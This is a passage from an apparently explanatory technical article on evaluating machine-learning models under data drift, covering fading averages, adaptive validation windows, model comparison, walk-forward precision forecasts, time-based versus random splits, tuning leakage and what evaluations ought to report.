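Gama and colleagues also ran the Page–Hinkley drift detector on these estimates, using four artificial streams and two learning algorithms. The detector missed the drift in seven of the eight combinations when it used the plain average, but found it in nearly every run with either kind of forgetting.

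Faster forgetting makes the estimate noisier. Prati and de Faria (2026) show in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that a fading average with factor α is as precise as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) independent cases, which is 399 cases for a factor of 0.995 and 99 for 0.98. The effective number is lower if errors cluster. With a factor of 0.98, it was about 95 on airline data but only about 11 on electricity-market data, though real drift may account for some of the loss on the electricity data.

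A short window may also contain no cases of a rare class, which leaves recall for that class undefined. If 5% of changes are defective and defects occur independently, a window of 60 changes has a 4.6% chance of containing no defect, and it takes 90 changes to bring that below 1%. When labels arrive late, the window has to be longer by the length of the delay. Windows that miss the rare class are more common when its cases arrive in bursts. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, a class that made up about 8% of cases arrived in bursts and was missing from 58% of 60-case windows, compared with less than 1% expected if cases arrived independently.

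When a class is missing from the evaluation data, its recall is undefined, but some software scores it as zero. In a small three-class example, Prati and de Faria get an average recall of 0.83 if they leave out the missing class and 0.56 if they count it as zero, so a dashboard could show a sharp decline when nothing had gone wrong. They recommend reporting no value for the missing class. They also suggest provisionally filling in missing labels with the model's calibrated probabilities. This recovered the true recall in some real data sets but only partly corrected precision and F1.

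### An adaptive window

A fading factor or window length chosen in advance may be wrong for the drift that occurs. The adaptive rolling window that Han and colleagues propose instead uses the data to decide how many past periods to include. It starts with a fixed model's losses on labelled cases outside its training data, grouped by period, and considers every window from the latest period alone to the whole history:

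1. For each window, calculate the average loss.
2. Estimate the noise in that average from the number of cases and the variance of their losses.
3. Compare the average with that of every shorter window. Subtract the noise of both windows from the difference. The largest remainder, or zero if none is positive, is the estimated bias from old data.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of noise and bias.

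Suppose a team has 500 labels a month. Going backwards from the latest month, its model's error rates were 12%, 11%, 12%, 33% and 33%. With the settings that Han and colleagues use in their experiments, the calculation gives:

| Months in window | Average error | Noise (points) | Estimated bias (points) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 11.7% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
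| 4 | 17.0% | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 20.2% | 2.0 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The method selects three months of data and estimates the error rate at 11.7%, whereas pooling all five months would give 20.2%. The selection requires no prior knowledge that something changed three months ago.

The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the estimate's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the error from the best window. Those factors matter in small samples. The guarantee also requires a more cautious estimate of the noise than the one in the table. At 95% confidence, the same data would give a four-month window and an estimate of 17.0%, because the larger noise allowance makes the bias from the fourth month undetectable.

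### Choosing between methods

Han and colleagues compare two models by applying the same procedure to the difference between the models' losses on each case. This often allows a longer window. If the second model's error rate were two percentage points higher than the first's in all five months, the gap would be constant even though both error rates changed sharply. All five months would then be useful for comparing the models, but only three for estimating either error rate.

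With more candidates, the method compares them in a knockout tournament, so eight models need seven comparisons. The guarantee for the tournament is narrower than the one for a single model, because it covers only numerical predictions scored by squared error and assumes that the distribution of inputs stays fixed.

Han and colleagues tested the tournament on two real tasks with different kinds of drift. One was to estimate the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that concerned deep learning, which changed slowly, with only five validation papers a week. The other was to choose among ten models of Dubai apartment prices in each of 192 months. Lower figures are better:

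| Validation window | Preprints, excess squared error (thousandths) | Apartment prices, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

A fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive one on both tasks, and each task had a fixed window that did slightly better. The adaptive method therefore mainly protects against choosing a bad window, such as 64 periods for the apartments or one for the preprints. On simulated data with strong drift and little noise, it beat every fixed window. It does not use seasons or trends. Even if every December resembles the previous one, it can't use data from last December without also including the eleven months since.

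For classifiers, Gama and colleagues suggest McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong. If only model A was wrong on n_A cases and only model B on n_B, the statistic is

(n_A − n_B)² / (n_A + n_B)

If one model alone is right in 60 cases and the other alone is right in 30, McNemar's statistic is 10, above the 99% threshold of 6.635. But on a long stream with drift, the test can become uninformative. In one simulation, once the statistic rose above the threshold, it never fell below it again, whatever happened later. Discounting older cases solved this, but the conclusion then depended on the fading factor, which sets how quickly they are discounted. A plot of the difference between the models in each period is more useful than a single test result for the whole history.

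The candidates should include a very simple method. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared learned intrusion detectors with a list of the program names and paths seen during training. The list matched or beat the selected existing learned systems on the main measures of alert quality.

### Forecasting the next quarter

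Suppose a walk-forward evaluation follows the team's retraining schedule over six successive quarters, with 500 alarms in each. The quarterly precision is 0.62, 0.54, 0.60, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.54, which averages 0.55. An evaluator who pooled the 3,000 alarms and treated them as i.i.d. would report a margin of error of 0.02.

That margin ignores the variation between quarters. The six scores have a standard deviation s of 0.076. If quarters vary independently around a stable average, roughly following a normal curve, the 95% margin for one new quarter is

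t · s · √(1 + 1/m) = 2.57 × 0.076 × √(7/6) = 0.21

where m is the number of quarters and t is the value from Student's t distribution for six observations. The forecast is therefore a precision somewhere between 0.34 and 0.76. More alarms per quarter would hardly narrow this range, because most of the spread comes from real differences between quarters. More quarters would help a little, by making the estimate of the spread more reliable.

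Few projects have enough history for time-ordered evaluation to give a narrow forecast, which is a fair objection to the method. Random folds usually give more consistent scores, but only because each fold mixes data from all the quarters, which hides the variation the team will face.

Overlapping runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Liu used two training windows that shared four of their five days, and acknowledges that this design cannot separate the effect of the time between training and testing from the effect of the particular test day. Chance in training also adds uncertainty. Liu measured 48 changes in calibration error after recalibration and found 43 of them statistically significant when only the test cases varied, but 20 of those 43 were within the variation produced by different random seeds. With millions of test cases, almost any difference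 is statistically significant for a single trained model, so an evaluator should also repeat the training.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A model may score worse in time order than under random folds because its training data are older or because the test period is harder. The OpenStack and Drebin comparisons separated these causes by testing older and newer models on the same data. A stricter design also trains each model on the same amount of data, so that only the age of the data varies.

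In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on data from one period at a time and tested it on data from other periods, across eight language tasks. For each year between the training and test data, F1 fell by an average of 7.7 points for predicting a politician's party from a tweet, but by only 0.3 points for predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews.

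Two other experiments with this design show a similar range of effects. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2015, using 2,366 intensive-care patients each time, and tested the models on patients from 2016. More recent training data helped only slightly. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that when the training data were about five years older, a model for writing news headlines lost roughly half of its advantage over a baseline that returned its input unchanged.

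The same idea can separate other causes. For a defect model, an evaluator could reserve part of one quarter for testing and train five models on equal numbers of changes:

| Training data | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| A. Other changes from the test quarter, chosen at random | | |
| B. The same, but with related changes kept on one side of the split | A | Dependence between neighbours |
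| C. The quarter before the test quarter, with final labels | B | One quarter of ageing |
| D. The same quarter as C, with labels as they stood at prediction time | C | Late labels |
| E. The quarter a year before C, with final labels | C | Another year of ageing |

Choosing the same season for C and E prevents a yearly cycle from being mistaken for ageing. Training models on different amounts of data from the same quarter would measure the effect of sample size. The evaluator should repeat the comparison for several test quarters, since an extra year may reduce performance by different amounts in each.

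"Ageing" here still includes every kind of drift. In the tweets Luu and colleagues used, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed, so some of the lost F1 may come from the changed class balance. Resampling each training set to the same balance would remove that part of the loss.

Holzinger and Colletti arrange their results in a matrix with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period. Comparisons within a column are fairer than comparisons along a row, because the difficulty of the test data varies between periods. However, their training sets are cumulative, so later models also have more training data, and comparisons within a column do not completely isolate the effect of a model's age.

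### The case for random splits

Another objection to splitting data by time is that it keeps the most recent data, which are often the most valuable, out of training. The team can fix this for the final model by retraining it on all the data after the evaluation. The problem is harder to solve during development, because many methods need validation data to decide when to stop training or which settings to use, and the model cannot learn from the latest data if they are used for validation.

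Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, compared ways of choosing validation data for eleven methods on a benchmark of timestamped tabular data. Choosing the validation data at random, instead of using the latest period, improved performance on later test data by an average of 2.17% but raised the standard deviation of the results by 154%. Training on the latest data and validating on older data gave almost the same improvement, 2.18%, and raised the standard deviation by only 17%. This second approach assumes that drift backwards in time is about as large as drift forwards.

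These results support a flexible choice of validation data but not a random test set, because in every case the test data came after all the training and validation data.

A random split can be the right test of how well a model fills in values within conditions it has already seen, which is what Chittamuru and colleagues say their split measured. If a ship's fuel meter had failed for scattered seconds during a recorded voyage, the owner could use the random forest to fill the gaps, and its score of 0.99 would be relevant. But that score would probably be much too high if the meter had failed for whole weeks. Comparing training and test scores under the random split would not reveal this problem, because the two were close for all six models in the study.

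### Tuning on the test period

Even if a model is trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, the evaluation uses information from the future when someone uses the test period to choose a threshold, a feature set or when to stop training. If twenty settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest measured score will exceed the true score by about 0.04 on average. The choice also adapts the model to the drift in that period, which no team could have done in advance.

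Guerra and colleagues avoid this by choosing each model's version and alarm threshold on validation data alone. They set the threshold at the highest score of any harmless process in that data. They also leave in the training data processes that later turned out to be part of an attack. Removing them would make the training data cleaner but would require knowledge from the test period.

In a walk-forward evaluation, the evaluator can tune the model separately for each test quarter, using only the quarters before it. If a team then chooses the method with the best average score across all the test quarters, that score is slightly too high. A forecast of the method's future performance should be based on later quarters that weren't used to choose it.

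### What to report

The basic result should be a curve with one score per period, because a single average hides how performance changes over time. The evaluation should also report the training window, the retraining schedule and the number of cases. A summary such as the area under time can accompany the curve but should not replace it.

An evaluation should also report the score for the worst period, because a team may stop using a model after one bad quarter. In the precision example, the average was 0.55, but the fourth quarter was only 0.41. Later quarters could be even worse. If the quarters vary independently around a stable average, the next one has a one in seven chance of being worse than all six so far.

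Evaluations should report the base rate for each period, because changes in it can explain much of the variation in scores. Liu lists the date, weekday, number of records and click rate of every test day, and the click rate ranges from 15.2% to 18.2%. In the precision example, suppose the shares of defective changes were 17%, 13%, 16%, 8%, 15% and 13%. A model that always flags 80% of defective changes and 10% of clean ones would produce the six precision scores. It would be equally good in every quarter, and the low score of 0.41 would come from the quarter in which only 8% of changes were defective. A team that could predict the next quarter's defect rate could forecast a much narrower range of precision than 0.34 to 0.76.

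Finally, the report should give the date the evaluator collected the labels and how much time each period's labels had to mature. Readers can then tell whether a recent decline in precision might disappear once late bugs surface.
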